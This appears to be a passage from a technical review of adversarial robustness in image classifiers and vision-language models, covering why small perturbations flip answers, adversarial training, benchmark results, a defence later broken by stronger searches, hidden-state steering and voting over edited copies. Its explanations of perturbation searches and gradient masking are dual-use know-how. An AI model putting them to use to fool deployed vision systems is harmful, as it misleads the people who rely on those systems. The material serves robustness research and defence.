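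The results for a classifier built on CLIP support this. It resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so its encoder always had the same number of inputs, but the mean squared change needed to flip its choices on the seed pictures still fell tenfold from the smallest picture size to the largest. The finer detail in the larger pictures may be responsible, or the resizing may play a part. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the general trend comes from geometry, the pictures or the design of the networks.

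At 400 by 400 pixels, producing a particular wrong label took on average 2.3 to 3.9 times the mean squared change needed to produce just any wrong label. That is only 1.5 to 2 times as much change per pixel value. A typical picture is therefore close to almost every class, including classes that look nothing like it.

### Errors in random noise

Geometry may also connect flips found by deliberate search with everyday errors. Ford and colleagues claim on theoretical grounds that if a classifier makes any mistakes on noisy or naturally varying images, it will also have adversarial examples when the input has many dimensions. The claim, summarised in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), applies to people as well as machines.

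The calculation is simple if the boundary between two choices is flat. Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the model makes an error on a share $p$ of the noisy copies. The distance from the original image to the boundary must then be

$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same function as in the certificate from randomized smoothing. With an error rate of 1%, the distance is 2.3σ. But the noise itself has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, or 388σ for a 224 by 224 colour picture. The shortest change that flips the choice is therefore about 167 times smaller than the noise.

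Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million only increases the distance to the boundary to 4.8σ. So a model can be almost perfect on noisy pictures and still be very easy to flip with a search. Real boundaries curve, so the exact numbers won't hold for a deep network.

### The images a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues argue that the dimension that matters is that of the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. For a class $c$, it contains every possible image $x$ to which the network gives a probability above 90%:

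$$\text{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

$D$ is the number of pixel values. To collect samples from the set, the researchers started with images of pure random noise and used gradients to adjust the pixels until the network was more than 90% confident. They then calculated the participation ratio,

$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along one of $D$ perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally along 20 directions and not at all along the others, the ratio is 20.

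| Model | Pixel values | Dimension of the model's set | Dimension of natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, estimated about 20 dimensions for natural CIFAR-10 images and at least 500 for the classifier's set. The samples from these ordinary models look like noise to people. With CLIP, a caption of random letters produced a set as high-dimensional as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

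If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, Salvatore and colleagues reason, any picture of a dog must be close to it. They illustrate this with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, placed at random among all possible images. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

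where $R$ is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid doesn't extend. Two random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each such direction adds 1/6. With $D$ = 3,072, these directions add 509 when $d$ is 20 and only 2 when $d$ is 3,060. The second term is the distance that remains in the other directions. In a simulation, the total fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for ellipsoids with all 3,072 dimensions.

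This shows that a higher dimension can bring the set closer, but it doesn't show that the set comes close enough for an invisible flip. A squared distance of 50 is an L2 length of 7.1, while changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8 levels gives a length of only 1.7.

### The test on 18 networks

If the theory is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that are farther from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found both patterns. The dimension fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from random noise rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural pictures were similar but slightly shorter. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

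A few samples from the most robust networks looked like the right object. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and its sets for these classes had dimensions of only 80 to 140.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become fully robust until these sets are as low-dimensional as the corresponding sets of natural images. The correlation doesn't establish this, because developers usually make networks robust by training them on perturbed images, which could both move the boundaries away and lower the dimension. A stronger test would be to lower the dimension in some other way and check whether robustness improves.

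One of their own networks also shows that robustness and dimension are only loosely related. It had 43% robust accuracy, yet its set had dimension 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs. A network can therefore become much more robust while its set for some classes still extends in almost every direction.

The two predictions are also not fully independent, because a short distance by itself produces a high measured dimension. The samples start as random noise, which varies equally in all directions. If a tiny adjustment is enough to make a network confident, the adjusted samples are still almost pure noise, so they have almost the full dimension.

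The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the difference between networks. Ordinary networks often give the correct label of a test picture a probability of at least 95%, while robust ones typically give it 60% to 70%. For a robust network, the set therefore leaves out many ordinary pictures that the network classifies correctly, and an image must be more extreme to be included.

The results are still evidence against one simple version of the theory by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a robust network ignores certain faint patterns. Such a network would accept images with any amount of those patterns, so the set of images it accepts should not shrink. But Salvatore and colleagues found that the whole set shrank to far fewer dimensions.

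### Interference between features

A network can represent a concept, such as fur or wheels, as a direction in the space of its hidden states. If it represents more concepts than the space has dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular. This is called superposition. Activating one concept then slightly activates others, which is called interference. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $a_i$ is how strongly the image activates it, the network's reading of concept $j$ is

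$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

Suppose "cat" has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated concepts. A perturbation that activates all 50 at a strength of 0.2 adds 1.0 to the reading for "cat", as much as a cat at full strength would. Ordinary photographs activate few concepts at once, so the interference stays small unless someone searches for a harmful combination. The perturbation would look like noise because the concepts it activates have nothing in common except their overlap with "cat".

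Stevinson and colleagues tested this with small networks on an artificial task. Each input value was evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the most evidence, so they could check whether a perturbation that changed the network's answer had also changed the right one. When a network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 searches. When it had fewer dimensions than classes, they did find them, and robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per dimension rose.

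They also report that the perturbations matched their theory's prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the networks were linear. In a linear network, the predicted direction is the gradient of the margin, which any good gradient search would follow.

In one study, when the inputs for different classes were independent, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and perturbations transferred between networks 5% of the time. When the inputs were correlated in a pattern that linked all the classes, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and transfer rose to 98%. Similar training data can therefore make networks vulnerable to the same perturbations by giving them the same pattern of interference.

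The evidence from image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues used the weights of a vision transformer's last layer to predict a perturbation's side effects, such as a lower score for "horse" when the perturbation changes "truck" to "car". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when they compressed the ten classes into two dimensions, but this reduced ordinary accuracy to 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation was only 0.16.

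Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have enough room in their last layer to keep ten classes separate, yet they still flip easily, so interference there is probably not the main cause. Interference in earlier layers could still matter, but it is harder to measure because nobody knows in advance which concepts those layers represent. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but vulnerability can also arise without it.

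Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition may be the primary cause of this vulnerability. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition made them easier to disturb. Training on perturbed inputs reduced both superposition and the vulnerability.

For ResNet18, an image classifier, they could not change the amount of superposition, so they estimated it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to rebuild a hidden state from a small number of features. The autoencoder rebuilt hidden states more accurately for robust versions of ResNet18, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. But robust versions might also be easier to rebuild because they discard fine detail. In the last stage of the network, a multi-step search increased the number of active features from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, while the one-step search barely changed the number.

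### What people see in the perturbations

If the perturbations meant nothing to people, they would affect human choices no more than similar noise does. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this on 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They computed the perturbations on ten networks with an added layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze. Participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a flickering pattern, and chose between two labels.

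In one condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog" and choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the intended label more often than chance in all three groups of classes. In another condition, one label was right, and participants made more mistakes than when the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The perturbations were large, at 32 or 40 levels, and people could see them.

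The main text gives no effect sizes, but Veerabadran and colleagues report them for what appears to be the same experiment. The perturbation raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% interval) compared with the upside-down version. Cohen's *d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66, which is conventionally a medium to large effect. Some of the increase may have occurred because the perturbation hid part of the object. With unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, people still misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls.

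Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people unlimited time to compare two versions of the same picture. In the most convincing experiment, with 389 participants, they perturbed each version towards a different class. They might show two versions of an omelette and ask which looks more like a cat. In alternate blocks they asked about the other class, so participants couldn't get a consistent result just by preferring the clearer picture.

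At a budget of 2 levels, people chose the version the perturbation favoured 52% of the time. A network not used to create the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was small (*d* = 0.18) but statistically reliable, and it was similar in two related experiments. Averaged over budgets of 2 to 16 levels, people chose the favoured version 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

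Studies with visible changes have found stronger agreement between people and networks, but this finding is disputed. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) tested whether people could guess a network's wrong label for altered and artificial images, including photographs changed only in a small patch near the edge. It reported that they could for several kinds of image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) found that this agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. It fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for the choice of images and labels. Participants may have been making educated guesses from clues such as colour. This criticism applies less to the omelette experiment, because both versions showed the same object and the changes were faint.

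Some perturbations therefore contain a faint trace of the intended class that people respond to, which fits the theory that networks use real patterns in photographs. But the response is so weak that it almost never changes what people think the picture shows. The experiments also don't rule out interference, since a perturbation could combine a little recognisable structure with many unrelated patterns.

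### Robust networks and human categories

If fragility came only from patterns that people don't use, a network trained to resist perturbations should classify pictures more as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which two of the classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might choose "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with ten judging each picture.

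The four classifiers matched one person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of the other nine people matched it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers did no better than chance.

The average had to be about 50%, however, because whichever label a person chose, exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers had chosen it too. The informative result is that none of the four classifiers matched people's choices clearly more often than the others. If one had shared people's categories, it would have matched their choices far more often, and the others far less.

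A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers did not agree with people more often. These pictures were unusually difficult for robust classifiers, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

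The pictures were also not slightly altered photographs. All four classifiers had been trained with a budget of 4 levels, which encourages a network to keep the same choice only for images very close to its training pictures. This training gives no direct guidance about where the boundary between "lion" and "race car" should lie farther from those pictures. A network can therefore become harder to flip without learning the categories that people use.

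### Explanations for pixelation and shifts

Most of these theories were designed to explain searched-for perturbations, and the experiments behind them rarely include mild edits. This is how far each one extends:

| Explanation | Searched-for perturbations | Light pixelation | Small shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effects that add up | Yes | If the edit happens to lower the margin | If the edit happens to lower the margin |
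| Patterns that people don't use | Yes | Possibly, by removing fine patterns | Little, since the patterns mostly remain |
| High-dimensional geometry | Shows how a flip can be nearby | Doesn't predict which edits reach it | Doesn't predict which edits reach it |
| Interference | Yes, in small networks | Untested | Untested |
| Aliasing | No | Partly, when software resizes the picture | Yes |

The theory of unused patterns predicts that pixelation, which averages small blocks of pixels, will often change the choice of a model that depends on very fine texture. Saxena and colleagues found small losses of accuracy under light pixelation, which suggests that the VLMs they tested don't depend heavily on such texture. However, accuracy can stay about the same even when many choices flip, if changes from wrong to right offset changes from right to wrong.

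The linear account also gives a rough threshold for mild edits. In the earlier example of a 224 by 224 picture with equal-sized weights and a margin of 0.5, the shortest change that flips the choice has an L2 length of 1.29. A longer change also flips it if enough of that change points in the same direction as the shortest one. For light pixelation, with a length of 7.6, the cosine between the two directions must exceed 0.17. For a slight shift, with a length of 45, it must exceed 0.029. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.003, so even the shift needs a cosine about 11 times larger than a random change would typically have.

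Real networks are not linear over such distances, so these figures are only a rough guide. But researchers could measure the same cosine for real edits, using the gradient of the margin at the original picture. If it were higher for edits that flip the choice than for those that don't, mild edits and perturbations found by search would probably share a cause. If it were no higher, the flips would more likely come from changes that the gradient misses, such as those from aliasing inside the network.

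## What reduces flips

A developer can make a model flip less often by training it on perturbed pictures or by adjusting its hidden states while it answers. Someone who can only send pictures to the model can still compare its answers on several slightly edited copies of the same picture.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label even after a search has perturbed the picture. Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a min-max problem:

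$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \eta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \Big].$$

The inner part is the highest loss that any perturbation η within the budget can cause for a picture $x$ with the correct label $y$. The outer part is a minimization over the weights θ of this worst-case loss, averaged over the training pictures. Training uses a gradient search to approximate the inner maximum.

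One training step works like this:

1. The program takes a batch of labelled pictures.
2. It holds the weights fixed and runs projected gradient descent on each picture to find a perturbation that raises the loss.
3. It computes the loss on the perturbed pictures, using their original correct labels.
4. It adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The next step needs a new search, because the adjusted network has different weak spots.

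In the earlier linear example, a perturbation of one grey level lowers the margin from 0.5 to −0.09, which raises the usual loss for two labels, $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{margin}})$, from 0.47 to 0.74. Suppose a pixel value is on average μ above mid-grey in pictures of one class and μ below it in the other. Ordinary training strengthens that pixel's weight at a rate roughly proportional to μ. In adversarial training, the perturbation reduces the difference by the budget ε, so the rate is roughly proportional to μ − ε. If μ is smaller than ε, the weight shrinks towards zero. The classifier therefore learns to ignore patterns fainter than the budget, even if they help it recognise unaltered pictures.

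### The cost in computation

A ten-step search runs the network forwards and backwards ten times before the run that updates the weights, so each training step takes about 11 times as much computation as usual. According to *Generalist++* (2025), this extra computation has limited adversarial training on large image datasets. The paper's ImageNet experiments used three search steps instead of ten.

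Training with a one-step search takes even less computation and can work almost as well. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared training methods for a small network on CIFAR-100. At a budget of 8 levels, training with a ten-step search gave 23.8% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, and two one-step methods gave 22.7% and 22.9%. At 32 levels, the ten-step method gave 4.1%, but one of the one-step methods fell to zero. The other, designed to prevent this collapse, gave 3.5%.

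### The most robust classifiers

These are the best results that Croce and colleagues list on RobustBench, together with two networks that had ordinary training:

| Pictures and budget | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Most robust | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | Most robust | 78.6% | 59.7% |
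| ImageNet, 4 levels | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5% | 0.0% |

The CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024 and the ImageNet record from a paper first posted in December 2023. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still ranked the same CIFAR-10 network first, and a month later *VanillaBench* found no entry on the leaderboard newer than 2024. Published work that isn't on the leaderboard may have done better.

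*VanillaBench* gives higher top figures, 75.3% on CIFAR-10 and 62.1% on ImageNet, but they come from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench includes other searches and lists the same two networks at 73.1% and 58.9%.

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has roughly doubled since 2019, when a robust ResNet-50 had 29.2%. But changes within the budget still flip the best network's choice on about 21% of the CIFAR-10 pictures it classifies correctly, and on about 24% for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues judge that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

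### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The robust ImageNet network in the table is more accurate on unaltered pictures than the ordinary one, but only because it has a newer and much larger design. It is fairer to compare two versions of the same network, ResNet-50. With ordinary training, it classifies 76.5% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 64.0% for an adversarially trained version listed on RobustBench, which has a robust accuracy of 35.0%.

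*VanillaBench* made the same comparison for every robust network whose exact design had a published accuracy under ordinary training. The robust versions were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The figures for ordinary training come from other people's runs, so some of the gap may reflect other differences in training.

Some methods recover part of the loss. *Generalist++* raised ResNet-50's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 64.0% to 65.5% and its robust accuracy by 0.9 points. MixedNUTS, another RobustBench entry, combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one, so every picture has to go through both. On ImageNet it reaches 81.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures and 58.5% robust accuracy. Compared with the most robust network, it gains 2.9 points on unaltered pictures and loses 1.2 points of robust accuracy.

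### Whether robustness carries over to mild edits

A two-pixel shift can far exceed a budget of 8 levels, so adversarial training gives a network no direct reason to keep its choice when a picture moves. RobustBench's results for corrupted ImageNet pictures, which average over many edits including severe ones, suggest that the benefit is small:

| Network | Training | Unaltered pictures | Corrupted pictures |
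|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.7% | 39.5% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | Adversarial | 68.6% | 36.1% |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 77.3% | 49.3% |

The adversarially trained network and the ordinary one each keep just over half their accuracy. AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary edits, improves accuracy on both kinds of picture.

Results on CIFAR-10 are more favourable to adversarial training. One network trained to resist L∞ perturbations classified 82.8% of corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 73.5% for an ordinary network, although the adversarially trained network was also larger and had extra training data. The benefit depends heavily on the edit. In dense artificial fog, the ordinary network was right 74.4% of the time, while three robust networks were right only 22.0% to 38.8% of the time. A developer worried about compression or shifts would do better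 to train on compressed or shifted pictures.

In a VLM, a developer can apply adversarial training to the image encoder alone. Because an encoder doesn't choose a label, the training can penalise the distance between its embedding of the perturbed picture and the original encoder's embedding of the unaltered one. If the embedding hardly moves, the language model receives almost the same input. This should make flips rarer, but a small remaining movement could still decide a near-tie between two words. RobustBench covers only classifiers, so a developer can't use its figures to predict how many of a VLM's flips a robust encoder would prevent, or whether the encoder would lose faint details that the VLM needs, such as small print.

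### A defence that failed a better test

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). Their network receives a stack of copies of the picture at several resolutions. To make each copy, the program shrinks the picture, adds random noise, enlarges it and adds more noise. The network predicts a label from several intermediate layers as well as the last one. A perturbation should then have to work at every resolution and fool most of the layers.

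A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that a layer with large scores doesn't dominate. It then subtracts the highest score any layer gives a label from all the scores for that label. Finally, it uses the third-highest score for each label, which keeps one layer's extreme score from skewing the result as it would skew an average.

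The defence initially looked strong. The released version had 47.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, compared with 42.7% for the most robust network on the leaderboard. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan searched for changes to a plain grey picture that raised a label's score, recognisable features of the labelled object appeared. This suggested that the network's gradients were useful and that a gradient search was therefore a fair test of the defence.

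Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the random noise and CrossMax were hiding useful gradients. In one check, they replaced the network's last layer with one for which every picture was certain to have a flipping perturbation nearby. The original search passed this check only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to test the defence. They then improved the search in stages, each of the last three rows adding to the row above:

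| Search, with a budget of 8 levels | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Perturbations computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

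The researchers tested only 100 pictures from each collection, so the final figures could be off by about six or seven points, but the fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be explained by sampling error. They used only known techniques. RobustBench would not have accepted this network, because its rules exclude random noise during classification.

The first version of the re-evaluation was also wrong. It reported that robust accuracy fell almost to zero, but its search ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's budget from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that the perturbations grew by about 8 levels per round and could reach 160. The re-evaluators acknowledged the mistake, and the table gives their corrected results. They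 now save the perturbed pictures and check them with a separate program.

In Fort's own search, which stayed within the budget, a stronger version of the network kept more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. This figure is preliminary and comes from a different model, so it doesn't contradict the 13.8%. It is still less than half of the original 47.9%.

Fort also questions whether every successful perturbation should count against the model. At a lecture, he showed the audience two perturbed pictures and a short list of labels. Most people gave the same answers as the model, a road for the picture that originally showed a house and a mountain for the one that originally showed the sea. A model that changes its answer when people do has not made the kind of mistake that robustness tests are meant to find. But these were two chosen examples, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some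 of their perturbations looked recognisable.

### Steering a model while it writes

FLIPDIR, which Jung and colleagues introduced together with VISFLIP in September 2026, aims to undo flips caused by mild edits. It leaves the model's weights alone and changes its hidden states while it writes. A developer first prepares it for one model, one set of questions and one type of edit:

1. The developer edits each calibration picture at random until the model's answer changes, and keeps at most one flipped version of each picture.
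2. For each pair, the developer records the model's hidden state just before it starts to answer, once with the original picture and once with the flipped version, and subtracts one from the other. For Qwen3-VL-8B, each difference is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the eight perpendicular directions that account for as much of these differences as possible.

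When the model answers a question about a new picture, it first computes the probabilities of the next token as usual. If the two most probable tokens are less than 0.3 apart, a gate opens. The gate closes when they are more than 0.7 apart, and in between it stays as it was. While the gate is open, FLIPDIR damps the part of the hidden state $h$ that lies along the eight directions and computes the next token again:

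$$h' = h - \alpha\, U U^\top h.$$

The columns of $U$ are the eight directions, and α sets the strength. With α = 1 the formula removes the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions, and with α = 0.5 it halves that part. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the only stored direction lay along the first, α = 0.5 would change the state to 1.5 and 4. The calculation doesn't need the unedited picture, so FLIPDIR can run on an edited photograph whose original no longer exists.

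Jung and colleagues examined 255 pairs of robot pictures with and without smudges on the lens. Eight directions accounted for about half of the total squared difference, compared with 4.7% for random numbers. Flips caused by one type of edit therefore involve similar changes inside the model, although some of the shared change may be unrelated to the flip.

### Restored answers and disturbed ones

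Damping can restore an answer that flipped, but it can also change one that was stable. These results count how often the model gave the answer it had originally given without FLIPDIR:

| Model, pictures and edit | Flipped answers restored | Stable answers kept on edited pictures | Answers kept on unedited pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, physics, exposure | 64.5% | 87.9% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, robots, exposure | 67.3% | 93.2% | 92.5% |
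| Qwen3-VL-8B, medical, rotation | 56.4% | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, physics, exposure | 50.0% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, robots, exposure | 55.0% | 87.8% | 88.2% |

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common flips are. Suppose Qwen3-VL-8B receives 1,000 physics pictures with altered exposure and 50 of its answers flip. At the rates in the first row, FLIPDIR would restore about 32 of those 50 answers and change about 115 of the 950 that had not flipped. More than about 16% of the answers would have to flip for it to restore more than it disturbed. For Gemma-3-12B on the same kind of picture, the threshold is 38%.

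This calculation measures agreement with the old model. If FLIPDIR ran on both the original and the edited picture, the two new answers might agree with each other even where both differed from the old model's answer. A user who wants consistent answers would care about that agreement, but the three scores don't measure it. A restored answer may also be wrong, though the original answer is usually more likely to be right, since the two models were right on only about 30% of the flipped pictures.

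Jung and colleagues combined the three scores into a harmonic mean, which is low if any of them is low. FLIPDIR had the highest mean in all 18 settings, beating the best rival by an average of 2.8 points. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the researchers chose FLIPDIR's strength and the layer it acts on separately for each setting, while at least two of the three rivals ran with their recommended parameters. They also found that differences of one part in a million in the stored directions can move the score by several points.

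The gate helps. On smudged robot pictures, FLIPDIR restored 66.3% of Qwen3-VL-8B's flipped answers with the gate and 52.3% when it damped every token. It also kept slightly more of the stable answers with the gate.

Preparing the directions takes a lot of work. Jung and colleagues ran 27,478 searches for pictures with both a flipped and an unflipped version. The searches used about 353,000 model calls, and 41% succeeded. Directions prepared for one type of edit may also work poorly for another. When Jung and colleagues applied directions prepared for contrast changes to rotated medical pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's combined score fell from 70.7 to 60.9, below the 65.2 of a rival method that needs no such preparation. They say they have not found one set of directions that works for every edit. A photograph from the internet may have gone through several edits, and the developer may not know which.

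FLIPDIR adds an estimated 8% to the computation needed to write an answer. It also needs access to hidden states, so customers of a commercial model can't add it themselves.

### Voting over edited copies

Customers can instead send the model several slightly edited copies of a picture and take the most common answer. If the answers differ too much, the system can pass the question to a person.

For small shifts, voting can guarantee that the answer stays the same if the margin is wide enough. Suppose a system asks a yes-or-no question about nine copies of a picture, each shifted by a different whole number of pixels from −4 to 4. Pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge. Suppose also that the model always gives the same answer to the same copy. Shifting the original picture by one pixel then replaces only one of the nine copies, so at most one vote changes. A 5–4 result could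 flip, but a 6–3 result could at worst become 5–4. A two-pixel shift replaces two copies, so a result of 7–2 or wider is safe.

An exposure change alters all nine copies at once, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Voting can still help if the copies flip independently. With five copies that each have a 10% chance of flipping, the majority answer flips only 0.9% of the time. If the same 10% of pictures flip in every copy, voting doesn't help. The NaturalBench results fall between these two cases. The pictures that flipped at all did so under about five of their 27 edits on average, so a majority vote would usually have matched the original answer.

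Voting is a weak defence against someone who searches for a perturbation. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) combined 50 runs of a network with random noise added to its layers. This raised accuracy by about 8 points against weak perturbations but lowered it against strong ones, probably because strong perturbations made most of the runs wrong. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that voting over transformed copies of a picture was less robust than expected when the attacker took the defence into account. Randomized smoothing, which votes over noisy copies, is provably robust, but only to small perturbations.

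### Stable answers are more often right

Abstaining also improves accuracy, because a model tends to be right when its answer is stable. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on NaturalBench. They edited the pictures, reworded the questions and translated them into other languages:

| Questions counted | Share of all questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 78.7% |
| Stable when the picture changes | 71% | 88% |
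| Also stable when the wording changes | 55% | 89% |
| Also stable in other languages | 43% | 91% |

These figures imply that the model was right on only about 56% of the questions where editing the picture changed its answer. A system that abstained on those questions would leave 29% of all questions unanswered, and its error rate would fall from 21% on all questions to 12% on the ones it answered. If it also abstained whenever rewording or translation changed its answer, the error rate would fall by only another three points, and the system would answer fewer than half of the questions.

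Stability in small models can also help predict whether a larger model is right. Rosenfeld and colleagues recorded which questions were stable for several small, downloadable models. They trained a linear classifier on three quarters of the questions to predict from these records whether Gemini 2.0 Flash had answered correctly, then tested it on the rest. At one setting, the classifier picked out 40% of Gemini's correct answers, and 92% of the answers it picked were correct. Selecting answers by Gemini's own confidence picked out only 21% of the correct answers at the same reliability.

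The classifier is useful when a commercial model doesn't reveal its confidence, but the gain is limited. Gemini was right on 82% of all the questions. Its accuracy was ten points higher on the answers the classifier selected, but those were only about 36% of the total. The classifier also needs questions with known answers for training, and a newer model might fail on different questions.

### Why a stable answer can still be wrong

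When Rosenfeld and colleagues edited the pictures, 12% of the answers that stayed the same were wrong. These errors make up about 40% of all the model's mistakes, and voting over similar copies of a picture would not reveal them.

Small edits test only whether the answer depends on details that the edits change. If a model counts six mugs because it mistakes the seventh for a bowl, it will probably make the same mistake after a two-pixel shift, so a vote over its answers for nine shifted copies would be unanimous for six.

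Pairing pictures that have different correct answers to the same question, as NaturalBench does, reveals when a model ignores the picture. The miscounted mugs are harder to catch, because the model may count correctly in one picture and still get the other wrong. Catching that mistake requires a person or another source of information that doesn't confuse the mug with a bowl.
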